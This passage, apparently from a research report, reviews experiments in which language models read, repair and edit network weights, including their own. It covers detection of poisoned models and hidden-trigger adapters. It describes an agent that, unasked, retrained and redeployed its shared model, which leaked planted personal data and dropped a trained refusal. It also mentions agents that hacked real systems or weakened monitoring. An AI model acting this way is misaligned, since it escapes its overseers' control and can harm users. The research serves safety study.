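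The networks look very different from trained ones. In the MIT group's Breakout network, only 815 of 20,486 weights differ from zero, and many of those are so large that the neurons work as on/off switches. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, and four compute the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle there. No part of the network uses information about the bricks.

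Goworek and colleagues gave this network's weights to Astra and Claude separately and asked each to turn them into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had in effect designed a program and then translated it into network weights, much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Earlier models could already design the program. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored only about 31.

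This also explains why the method fails at recognising handwritten digits, since no short set of rules tells a 4 from a 9. The networks that Astra wrote for this task were right only 49.6% of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and training a network of the same size on examples gets 96.7%. Guessing would get about 10%, so Astra did turn some general knowledge of digits into weights. The comparison on games also favours the method because the MIT group's trained networks were probably weak. Other researchers have reported a score of 679 on Breakout with a better-tuned version of the same training method, though their scoring may differ.

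Kundu found the same habit when Claude repaired two failing controllers. Nine of its ten edits switched off the trained neurons and put a textbook controller in their place. One of the failing controllers drove a car that couldn't get up a hill, and all five edits raised its success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. The other flew a lunar lander that hovered without landing, and the best edit landed it between the flags 85.6% of the time. Astra's repair of the stalled car was closer to a real repair, because it added a few neurons for the ramp and left the trained network in control afterwards.

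### What a reader gets from raw weights

Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra and Claude can name the game from the network's weights. Both were right 12 times out of 12, and shuffling the weights reduced their accuracy to chance. However, most of the information comes from the first layer.

The game networks see a 10-by-10 grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. As with the email neuron, a weight's slope is proportional to its input, so an input that is always 0 leaves its weights at their small starting values. The paddle in Breakout stays in the bottom row, so only that row of the player's inputs ends up with large weights. The first layer is therefore roughly a map of where things appear in the game. The programmer Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can turn it into a picture that people can read too.

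To test whether Astra could identify more than a game's map, the Turing team trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified the game and all nine holes, but it reported that the player caught moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to hit them. In a game where an asteroid falls towards a spaceship, it described the layout almost exactly but never identified that the ship was firing, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. Astra did slightly better on the shooting game, identifying in one of three runs that "up" and "down" fired shots.

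Claude often resorted to likely guesses in Kundu's tests. It answered "English" all 15 times when shown the middle layers of models trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters or English. For the Python model, it measured a vocabulary about the right size for code but then explained that evidence away. Claude was much more reliable at identifying structure. It included the measured copying head in its answer in all 15 runs, and it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

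### Looking for poisoned models

If a language model could find hidden faults from weights alone, people could check a model before running it. In the MIT group's one test of this, Astra failed to pick out the model that agreed with everything its user suggested. In Kundu's version, Claude identified the agreeable model in all six attempts, but it had the tables that link the model's internal numbers to words. The agreeable models had also learned to repeat an answer label such as "B", which leaves an unusually clear trace. The six attempts covered only three pairs of models, with two similar attempts on each, and guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

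Goworek and colleagues set a harder task with small language models of 190 million weights. The poisoned ones wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They also trained adapters, which are small add-on edits, for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run any code:

| Which of the two is bad? | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clean model or one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
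| Clean model or one poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless adapter or one that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter or one with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Guessing would give seven or more correct answers out of ten about 17% of the time, so only the first and third rows are good evidence of detection. Even the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Astra took some very rare tokens with unusual weights in the poisoned model for the trigger. Those weights were probably a by-product of the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. In the second comparison, Astra's usual explanation, that the bad model had learned to stop early, was wrong.

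Astra never identified a trigger or described what a bad model would do. In every case, it was also told that one of the two models was bad, and it had the other for comparison. Someone who downloads a single model from the internet doesn't know whether it is bad and has no second model to compare it with. The last row of the table is the most worrying for that person, because ordinary testing tends to miss hidden triggers.

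### The argument over "native" reading

The MIT post's subtitle claims that language models can "natively" read and write weights. The programmer Matthew Honnibal objected that "natively" covers very different set-ups, because only three experiments used raw weights alone and every experiment on a language model used Python. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of networks, thought Astra was surprisingly good at an older style of that research but saw nothing spooky in it. Maier notes that Astra found the copying heads by a method people had already published. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the abilities probably emerged because the model had trained on people's earlier experiments.

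These objections are good reasons to doubt that the model has a special sense for weights, but they don't make the skill less useful. A model that applies published methods correctly can do work that previously required a specialist. Kundu's ten experiments cost $83.38 in Claude fees, not counting the computers that trained and tested the networks. The skill is also recent. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks and could not write a working network. Less than a year later, Astra could identify the games and write working networks, and nobody appears to have trained it specifically for the task.

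Every network that Astra read or edited was thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Astra's own weights stayed the same. Some readers of the MIT post speculated that a model could use the same method on itself, and other researchers tried this with small models later that month.

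## Language models that edit their own weights

Later in November 2026, three groups each gave a language model access to its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights examine itself, test possible edits and decide whether to submit one. In *Self-WSP*, Guoming Ling and colleagues put a model with 0.8 billion weights into an automatic loop of proposing and testing edits. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) built a loop called SelfWrite, in which a model with 27 billion weights writes programs that construct the edits.

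None of the three used gradient descent, which still computed every weight change in the SEAL experiments of Zweiger and colleagues. All three models improved on held-out mathematics problems. The set-ups differ in how much of the work the model did:

| | Fan and colleagues | *Self-WSP* | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| What the editor can do | Run Python on the weights and run the edited model up to 20 times | Read a few statistics and fill in a form | Run Python with a set of editing tools, for up to 30 rounds |
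| What decides whether to keep an edit | The model, after seeing a test result | A fixed rule | A fixed rule |
| Which weights write the next edit | The original ones | The edited ones | The edited ones |

### Eight sessions with a 27-billion-weight model

A session begins with a diagnosis, in which Qwen3.5-27B answers 256 practice problems and gets its graded answers back. It then works in Python, where it can read its weights and write new values into a copy, but all training tools are blocked. It can run the copy on text to inspect its internal activity, or compare the edited and unedited weights on the same problems. Fan and colleagues prohibited changes to the output layer and changes that only rescale a whole matrix. Such edits can work like a higher temperature, which explained part of Claude's success with the smaller Qwen model.

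In the diagnosis, nearly all the answers that the model finished were correct, but many others ran out of tokens. One unfinished answer kept repeating four sentences in which the model said that the answer was 6 and that it would now write it out. The model worked out from its internal activity that it was returning to the same state every 32 tokens. It tried weakening the direction associated with the loop, which helped on ten looping problems it had picked itself. The edit made almost no difference on a wider set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

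Another early session produced a small gain, from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan and colleagues then added an acceptance test. Before the model submits an edit, the system tries it on 256 problems that the model can't see and reports the result. The model alone decides what to do next, although the researchers recommend that a person confirm any new version before use. These are the first eight sessions under this procedure:

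| Session | Edit | Gain in the acceptance test | Decision | Held-out accuracy (57.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster forgetting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | Submit | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reverse one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | Submit | 61.3% |
| 3 and 4 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – |
| 5 | Change the forgetting rate in layer 62 | 0.2 points | Withdraw | – |
| 6 | Change the forgetting rate in 9 layers | 0.2 points | Withdraw | – |
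| 7 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – |
| 8 | Slightly faster forgetting in 48 layers | 2.5 points | Submit | 63.8% |

Held-out accuracy was measured on 490 new problems with eight answers each. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1), far more than chance would produce with three edits to choose from.

That edit is very simple. Session 8 added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in the 48 of the model's 64 layers that use linear attention. These layers store what the model has read in a fixed-size memory and gradually forget it. According to the model, the change makes them forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit in session 2 looks more like Astra's. The model measured how its activity differs between finished and unfinished answers, then subtracted five times the activity's component along that difference, which reverses the component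 and makes it four times as strong.

Both edits mainly helped the model finish its answers. With the session 8 edit, the share of answers that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Only about one in six of the original model's unfinished answers was looping. The others were still in progress, so a higher token limit would probably have let the model finish some of them too, but it would have required more computation.

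It is unclear how well the model understood what it was doing. It diagnosed the symptom correctly and, in session 2, based its edit on a measurement. But its best edit changed the same setting by the same amount everywhere, and Fan and colleagues did not compare it with random or systematic changes to that setting. The acceptance test also did not measure the size of the gain reliably. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, but one turned out to gain 0.5 points and the other 6.6, possibly in part because the test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens.

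Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, which makes the process sound more cumulative than it was. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so session 8 did not build on session 2. The three submitted edits happened to come in order from worst to best, which a random order would produce one time in six.

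### Repairing a damaged copy

Unfinished answers may not have a single cause that an edit can remove, so Fan and colleagues also created a fault that had one. In a copy of the model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the normal spread. The copy could no longer solve any problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

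The repair went as follows:

1. The model saw the copy's internal activity grow sharply from layer to layer and guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. Its edits there didn't help.
2. It compared the largest weight with the median weight in many of the matrices through which layers write their output. In the damaged matrix, the largest was 1,397 times the median. In the others, the ratio was never above 163.
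3. It capped the weights in that matrix and in layer 0 at five times the median, which made things worse.
4. It raised the cap to 15 times the median and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others. The copy began to solve problems again, and the model submitted this edit.

On 200 held-out problems, the repair raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. On six sets of image problems, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

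This is the best evidence from the three experiments that a model can find the cause of a fault. After its hypothesis failed, the model located the damaged matrix by measuring. But it then wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread and made 19 other changes. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems, 22 points more than with all 20 changes.

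The fault was also easy to spot. The researchers had first tried noise 20 and 60 times the normal spread, and the model worked almost as well as before. Only extreme damage broke it, and anyone who lists the largest weight in each matrix will notice such damage. The editor was also undamaged, so the experiment resembles Astra's repair of another network more than a damaged system repairing itself.

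### Smaller models in the same workspace

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the same family, and none of them improved or repaired anything:

- **2 billion weights.** About 90% of its code failed when it worked on itself. It never ran a test, and at one point it wrote that it was a text model without weights to edit.
- **4 billion weights.** It added random noise and made other guesses. In all 17 tests, the edited model solved nothing, but it kept adding changes until it had altered 240 matrices and other groups of weights. It withdrew them only at the end.
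- **9 billion weights.** It also added noise, but tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Behaviour differed strikingly between model sizes, but each size completed only one session per task under equal conditions. In the session where the 27-billion-weight model had the same token limit as the others, it withdrew its edit too. It succeeded on its own weights only when shorter answers made testing faster. It clearly differed from the other models in that it took its test results into account.

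That leaves open whether a small model could improve if something else ran the tests and decided which edits to keep. *Self-WSP* tried this with a model less than half the size of the smallest one here.

### A fixed loop around a small model

Ling and colleagues used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model in which Astra had repaired a looping fault. It plays two roles, solving mathematics questions as the solver and proposing changes to its weights as the editor. Each step of the loop works like this:

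1. The editor sees a list of the 318 tensors it may change, along with results on practice questions. A tensor is a matrix or other array of weights.
2. It picks one or two tensors, and the system shows it their average, their spread and up to 64 of their values.
3. It fills in a form that specifies a block of weights, one of seven operations, such as "add" or "multiply", and usually a number.
4. The system applies the edit to a copy and tests the copy on two separate batches of practice questions.
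5. If the copy solves enough extra questions in total and does no worse on either batch, it replaces the current model. It then both solves the questions and proposes the next edit.

The form does much of what the smaller models in the other experiment could not do. The editor writes no code, can't produce an edit of the wrong shape, and doesn't decide whether to keep an edit. Even so, 69% of its 11,580 proposals were invalid, mostly because they repeated earlier edits or rescaled a whole tensor, which the instructions forbade. The system kept only 12% of the valid ones.

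The successful edits produced large gains. The best model went from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, and another from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. Astra's edit scored 66.9% and 49.5% on the same tests, so the small model nearly matched a far more capable editor on GSM8K.

One model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 after changing only 16 numbers. Each number belongs to one part, or head, of the first linear-attention layer and sets how fast that head's memory decays. The numbers are logarithms of the decay rates, so when the editor added −3.2 to all 16, it cut each rate to e^(−3.2), or about 4%, of its former value. A later edit multiplied three of the numbers by −5.179. Such small changes could have a large effect because of the looping fault. Almost every answer that an edit made correct was one that the original model had never finished.

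This edit began by slowing forgetting in the first layer of a small model, whereas the best edit to the 27-billion-weight model sped up forgetting in 48 layers. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and layers differ, but they make it harder to believe that either editor had found a general cause of unfinished answers.

### Copied numbers and false explanations

The editor's explanations of its edits show little understanding. For the edit that brought the model to 61.0% on GSM8K, the editor read two tensors in the first layer, one of which had an average of −1.979. It multiplied part of the other tensor by −1.979 and added −1.979 to the one with that average. Its stated reason was that an earlier multiplication by this number was a mistake that needed undoing. There had been no such multiplication, and the edit itself performed one. Even so, the number of correct answers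 jumped from 12 to 78 on one batch of 128 practice questions and from 20 to 87 on another.

The editor often copied from what it had read. Depending on the setting, between 9% and 28% of the numbers in valid edits matched a statistic it had just read. The −5.179 in the 16-number edit was probably copied too, since those numbers averaged −1.979 − 3.2 = −5.179 after the first change. The full explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," which the editor had copied from an answer to a practice question.

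The editor seems to have favored the first layer because it came at the top of the list of tensors. Ling and colleagues first listed the tensors in random order, and 2.9% of valid edits went to the first layer. When they listed them by layer, 62% did. The preference appeared before the editor had seen any test results in a round. The first layer happened to contain the settings that stop the loops.

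### Random search and ordinary runs

If the editor was mostly guessing, a program that guesses at random might do as well. Ling and colleagues built one that picks a tensor, a block, an operation and a number by chance, then passes the result through the same tests. They compared it with self-editing in the version with the shuffled list:

- **GSM8K:** the best model from random search scored 32.8%, and the best from self-editing scored 31.9%.
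- **MATH-500:** random search with the same number of edits found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3%. With about 70% more edits, random search reached 13.6%.

For each of the two kinds of question, they also applied 352 random edits to the original model, one at a time. On GSM8K, 24 edits raised the score by more than the usual variation between runs, and 78 lowered it by more than that. The best random edit reached 22.3%, about the same as a simpler edit that Astra had produced. But the best self-edited model from the shuffled version beat all the random edits in the same comparison. The editor's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance, at least on harder problems.

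Random changes to a model's weights can compete with standard training methods. In *Iterative RandOpt*, researchers repeatedly added random noise to the weights of a 7-billion-weight model, kept the versions that did best and trained a single model on their combined answers. The resulting model scored 92.9% on GSM8K, beating standard reinforcement learning methods with the same computing budget. A gain from a self-edit is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless it exceeds the gain from a random search of equal size.

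The highest scores in *Self-WSP* all come from the version with the list in layer order, and Ling and colleagues had not yet run random search on that version for comparison. A random program that favoured the top of the list might have found the same settings.

The highest scores also say little about a typical run. Ling and colleagues selected the three runs in each setting that did best on separate validation questions. To see how ordinary runs fared, they also chose several in advance and tested them whatever happened:

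| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary runs, average of six | about 36.5% | about 14.7% |
| Best selected model | 61.0% | 24.7% |
| Best selected model after further editing | 62.2% | 32.2% |

The average combines two groups of runs. On GSM8K, 11 of the 24 runs gained more than 23 points on the validation questions, and the other 13 gained less than 10, depending on whether they found one of the few very effective edits.

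Gains sometimes accumulated. One model rose from 8.3% to 25.4% on MATH-500 after four more rounds of editing, then to 32.2% after another eight, which changed only two numbers. But most of the improvement came soon after the switch to the ordered list, when the models found the settings in the first layer. Three runs that Ling and colleagues had chosen in advance show the usual results of the last eight rounds: one gained three points, one ended where it began, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

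### How SelfWrite builds an edit

SelfWrite keeps the fixed loop but uses a much stronger model with much better tools to write the edits. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B answers 500 new practice problems four times each. It then works in eight separate sessions, each ending with a program that builds one low-rank edit. The system tests every edit on the same 500 hidden problems, called the gate. If the best edit beats the current version, it becomes part of the model, and the changed model writes the next eight programs.

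Zhang and Li give an example of such a program, which in simplified form does this:

```
wrong = up to 64 problems the model failed all four times
right = up to 64 problems the model solved all four times
for each of layers 44, 48 and 52:
    d = average activity on wrong - average activity on right
    scale d to length 1
    for each output matrix W in the layer:
        add the edit -0.5 × d dᵀW
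if the edit makes correct practice answers less likely:
    halve the edit
```

The direction d represents how the layer's activity differs between the model's failures and successes. The formula is the same as in Astra's repair, but c = 0.5 halves the signal along d instead of reversing it. The system rejects any edit with a rank above 64 or a size above 10% of the original matrix's.

Problems that the model always fails are probably harder than those it always solves, so d may partly measure difficulty instead of bad reasoning. For this reason, Claude had decided against removing such a direction from the smaller Qwen model. The gate would reject a harmful edit, but it can't show why an edit helped.

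Zhang and Li ran five generations. The gate consists of 2,000 answers, four for each problem, so the gains are easy to convert:

| Generation | Gate accuracy | Gain in points | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.95% | – | – |
| 1 | 75.15% | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45% | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0.00 | 0 |

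On a separate held-out test of 500 problems, with four attempts at each, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The final model solved 424 of the problems at least once, compared with 413 for the original.

The program above is only an illustration. Zhang and Li don't show the programs that produced the accepted edits, so we can't tell from their results whether the model understood a weakness in itself or tried eight reasonable ideas and let the gate pick one.

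### How much the best of eight gains by luck

A model samples its answers at random, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time. If eight edits have no effect at all, one of them will still score highest. Zhang and Li publish no random control or margins of error, but their figures allow a rough estimate of this luck:

1. **Variation in one score.** On the held-out test, the original model got 23.7% of its answers wrong. Problems that it failed all four times account for 17.4 points of this. Only the remaining 6.3 points come from problems that it sometimes solved. This implies that a score on 500 problems has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points, or about 0.5.
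2. **The best of eight.** The highest of eight random scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above their mean. Eight useless edits would therefore produce an apparent gain of 1.42 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points.
3. **The best of forty.** The gains in the table add up exactly, so each winner's lucky score apparently became the one to beat in the next generation. Luck then grows slowly. The highest of 40 random scores is about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the total about 1.1 points.

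By this estimate, no single generation's gain is convincing. Even the first generation's gain of 1.20 points would appear about one time in five if the edits were useless. The total gain of 2.50 points is harder to explain by luck alone. The interval for session 1 of Fan and colleagues suggests a larger standard deviation, about 0.7 points for a set of this size, which would raise the estimates to 1.0 points for one generation and 1.5 for all five.

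The held-out gain of 1.45 points is better evidence. It is about 1.5 to 2 times the standard deviation of a difference between two scores, so it is probably real. The gate gain was 1.05 points larger than the held-out gain, close to the estimated 1.1 points due to luck.

An edit that helps on the problems used to design it may not help on new ones. In another experiment, reported in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed an edit to stop a cut-down language model from looping. The model solved 81 of the problems used to design the edit, up from 71 without it. On new problems, it scored 4.8 points lower with the edit, though the uncertainty range included a small gain.

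### Whether the edited models became better editors

Fan and colleagues could not observe recursion, because the original model ran every session. In *Self-WSP* and SelfWrite, the edited model wrote the next edit, so recursion was possible.

Ling and colleagues tested whether self-editing makes a model a better editor. They compared the normal loop with a frozen-editor version, in which the original weights are used to generate every edit and only the solver changes. On average, the two performed about equally well, and so did random search.

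This result is less surprising because the edits fixed the solver's tendency to get stuck in the long reasoning it does before answering. The editor works with this reasoning turned off, so it had little to gain from the fix. The result therefore doesn't rule out recursion in a system where editing and problem-solving depend on the same skill.

SelfWrite is closer to such a system, because its editor also reasons at length. Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model remains an effective editor, citing a gain of 0.70 points in the fourth generation. But the best of eight useless edits would show about that much gain by chance, and the fifth generation brought no improvement. Later editors could also read the best earlier programs and look up the scores of all previous attempts, so any improvement in their edits could have come from this information rather than from their weights.

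A fairer test would have the original model and the fourth-generation model edit the same weights using the same notes, much as the *Hyperagents* experiment gave its original and improved editors the same agent to edit. SelfWrite had no such comparison with a frozen editor.

SelfWrite gives modest evidence that gains can accumulate. Its final model contains four edits, written by four successive versions, and probably outperforms the original on new problems. Zhang and Li recorded a held-out score after every generation but published only the first and the last, so how much each edit contributed is unknown. The first edit may account for most of the gain.

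## A coding agent that retrained and replaced its own model unasked

The systems described so far edited themselves because people had set them up to do it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, for example, the model's task was to improve its own weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular on 16 September 2026, describes a coding agent that had no such task. Irregular told the agent to fix an application that was giving its users wrong answers. The agent traced the problem to the language model behind the application, fine-tuned that model and put the new version into service. The agent ran on the same model, so it had also replaced the model for future copies of itself.

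### One model in two roles

The experiment used an open-weights model, which anyone can download, run and retrain because its developer publishes the weights. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies it as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. One copy ran the coding agent and another ran the application, and both loaded their weights from the same saved file, called a checkpoint.

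Irregular considers this setup realistic because more organisations now run open-weights models themselves, to save money or keep control of their data, and a capable model can do several jobs. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra couldn't replace its own model in this way, because OpenAI keeps the model's weights on its own computers.

The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented for the experiment. (A query language is a set of commands for working with a database.) A user might ask it to subtract 1.09 from every rating in a table called "rows" and put the results in a new column. The correct translation was:

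`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

A model that had never seen kelp could understand the request perfectly and still get this wrong. It might answer in SQL, the most widely used real query language:

`SELECT *, rating - 1.09 AS rating_new FROM rows`

This does much the same calculation, but a model can't infer from general database skill that kelp uses `derive` to make a new column. The application scored 0% on held-out kelp queries at the start, so any correct answers after the repair had to result from it.

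The agent's instructions were short. According to TechRadar, Irregular told it that users kept getting wrong answers on kelp queries and added: "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." Shell access lets an agent run commands on the computer, much as an engineer would. The message didn't mention training, changing weights or installing a new model, and it didn't rule them out. The agent could use:

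- the application's code
- tools for testing the application's answers
- programs for training a model
- the model's weights
- the deployment path, meaning the means of putting a new version into service

The last item matters most for self-editing. Without it, the agent could have trained a better model, but the application and later copies of the agent would have kept using the old one.

### What made retraining more likely

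The agent's diagnosis was reasonable, since the model didn't know kelp. Instead of retraining the model, an engineer might put a short kelp manual in the application's prompt, so that the model could look up the right words each time, or write a small program that converts the model's answers into kelp. Both remedies would change only the scaffold around the model.

Irregular found that agents were less likely to choose fine-tuning when the application offered a clear fix of this kind. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools. The choice also depended strongly on how capable the agent's model was. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the project's files suggested training or changing the model.

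This looks like ordinary engineering judgement, in which the agent considers the available tools and picks a fix that seems likely to work. The result therefore depends on the environment, which Irregular designed. Storing training programs within reach of the weights is itself a hint to use them, even if no document recommends it. An agent with the same model but no training tools would have had to obtain or write them first, and many agents would probably not have attempted that for a routine complaint.

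Agents completed the full update less reliably than they proposed it. A proposal takes one sentence, but to complete the update, the agent must prepare training examples, run the training, check the result, save the weights in a form the application can load, and switch the application over. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

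Some of these steps still seem to be hard for agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents working alone succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a model and delivers its answers. OpenAI's systems are far larger and more complicated than a test application, so these percentages don't show how often Irregular's agents finished the job. But they suggest that better agents will close much of the gap between proposing an update and completing one.

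### Two changes that outlasted the repair

Irregular tested the retrained model for two kinds of unwanted change and found both.

The first was that the updated model could reproduce sensitive information it had learned, even without access to the original source. TechRadar reports that Irregular had planted six fake values, including an email address and a home address, and that the new model reproduced three of them. Six values are too few to show how often this would happen in practice, but leaking even one real password could cause harm. Organisations usually protect such information by limiting who can open a file, but that limit doesn't apply to weights that have memorised part of the file, and deleting the file doesn't change the weights.

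The second change was the loss of a trained refusal. Irregular had trained the model not to answer questions about certain fictional competitors, but it answered them after the agent retrained it. This result is less surprising than the first, because in this test the agent had been told that the application was refusing too many questions, and removing a refusal was close to what Irregular had requested. But user complaints look the same whether a refusal is a mistake or a policy that someone chose for good reason, so an agent that sees only the complaints may treat the policy as a bug.

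This refusal was also narrow, and Irregular had added it for the test. A model's general safety training covers far more situations, and the experiment doesn't show that a routine repair would remove it as easily. TechRadar reports that Irregular expects agents in real use to find similar workarounds "without human assistance" as they become more capable. That wording may mean people gave the agent some help in the test.

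Both changes affected every service and every coding agent that used the shared model. Shared libraries, which are code that many programs use, pose a similar problem because a change made for one program can break another. An engineer can read the changed lines in a library and search for every program that relies on them, but nobody can read a fine-tuned checkpoint that way. Someone would have to retest each service, and the tests would find only the problems their designers had thought of.

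The agent could in principle have avoided much of this by storing the kelp edit separately, as a LoRA. If the application alone had loaded it, the coding agent would have kept its old model and the change would not have spread to the other services. The application could still have leaked memorised data.

### An unplanned form of self-editing

This counts as self-editing because the agent made a lasting change to the weights it runs on. The method resembles SEAL's, except that Irregular's agent decided on its own that the model needed an edit and also deployed the edited model.

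There is little reason to call the result self-improvement. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) limits that term to agents that retain an update, use it in later coding, and code better, more reliably or more efficiently as a result. It also requires a comparison with the agent before the update, under similar conditions. A coding agent that has learned kelp is better at writing kelp, but that skill is of little use in most other jobs, and the training might have made it a slightly worse programmer.

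Recursion is even further off, because knowledge of kelp doesn't help a model run the next round of training. But a loop could form without anyone planning it. Suppose a company leaves such an agent in charge of maintenance. A complaint arrives, the agent retrains the shared model, and the next complaint goes to an agent running on the new version. After a year, the company would have a model that dozens of its predecessors had edited, each for an unrelated reason.

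Nothing in that loop would push the model towards becoming a better editor, and damage could build up from one repair to the next, as it did over 100 SEAL edits. An agent that tested only the application's kelp answers would miss most of this damage, including any to its own ability to make repairs.

### How far to trust the result

Irregular is an AI security company, so it benefits when customers worry about what agents might do and adopt the kind of controls it recommends, such as rules on who may approve a changed model. Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier* describes it as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Irregular's commercial interest is a reason to look carefully at the environment, since the company chose which tools to give the agent, but not to doubt that the agent did what Irregular describes.

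Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* recounts that critics made a similar objection to earlier safety experiments, arguing that the simulated scenarios were too contrived or too simple to predict real behaviour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems without anyone asking them to. These incidents weaken the objection, since they show agents outside a simulation taking drastic and unrequested routes to a goal. They provide less support for Irregular's particular finding, because the models were hacking, not retraining themselves, and in many of the attacks they were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

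One of the incidents involved Irregular itself. In Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, a Meta spokesperson blames an Irregular misconfiguration for giving one of Meta's models internet access during a security test. The model then broke into another company's systems. This makes the September experiment seem less artificial, because if security specialists can give an agent more access than they intended, an ordinary company could easily leave its weights and deployment path open to a coding agent.

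*MISR*, an earlier and independent set of tests, measures whether agents can reason about themselves when this helps with a task, and some of its tests involve self-modification. Only the most capable models showed this ability, which fits Irregular's finding that stronger models were more inclined to propose retraining. But *MISR* measures ability, not how often agents would choose to retrain themselves during routine work.

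Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* provides closer evidence on how agents interpret their instructions. It describes two cases from October 2026 in which agents on routine coding jobs took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken safeguards.

### Whether intent matters

The agent was trying to make kelp queries work, and the model it needed to fix happened to be its own. Nothing in Irregular's account suggests that it set out to change itself. An agent could find the faulty model, retrain it and install the new version without recognising the model as its own, treating it as just another part of the application.

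Some risks of retraining a model don't depend on why it was retrained. The model can reveal a customer's address that it memorised, comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, or have damage that nobody has noticed yet.

Intent affects how an agent responds to obstacles. Irregular's agents were less likely to retrain when they had a clear fix in the application, as one would expect if their only aim was the repair. An agent trying to change itself would have a reason to retrain even when a simpler fix was available. It might also look for a way around a rule against retraining, whereas an agent without that aim would probably follow the rule and edit the prompt instead.

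The training examples would differ too. An agent fixing kelp queries writes examples about kelp, and any other changes to the model are accidental. Over a long series of repairs, these accidental changes would probably push the model in many different directions. An agent with its own aim could choose examples that made its successor more likely to share that aim, and do the same in every later round. The changes would then add up in one direction, which makes deliberate self-editing the more serious danger.

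Accidental self-editing is harder to anticipate than deliberate self-editing in one respect. Developers try to detect models that deceive people or resist control, but an agent like Irregular's could pass every such test without hiding anything. Its log would show normal engineering work: a complaint, a diagnosis, a training run and a new version in service.

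## Models that help build their successors at AI companies

Irregular's agent retrained a finished model, leaving most of it unchanged. AI companies use their models to help build the next model, which can have new data, a new architecture, new training code and entirely new weights. Models did a growing share of this work in 2025 and 2026, although people still ran the process and decided what to build.

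### Data and architecture

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts with a huge collection of text. People choose the sources, and models now rewrite part of the text before training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this for Kimi K2 in 2025. A model correctly answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions after ten passes over the original text, compared with 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewordings. SEAL used the same effect on single passages.

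Published work on architecture mostly involves small models. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) describes agents that designed, coded and tested new forms of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. The agents ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 hours of processor time and found 106 designs that the researchers rated above human-made ones. But the test models had at most a few hundred million weights, and a design that outperforms others at that size can do worse than them in a model a thousand times larger. People still choose which designs to train at full size, because a wrong choice can waste months of computing.

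### Training code and the code beneath it

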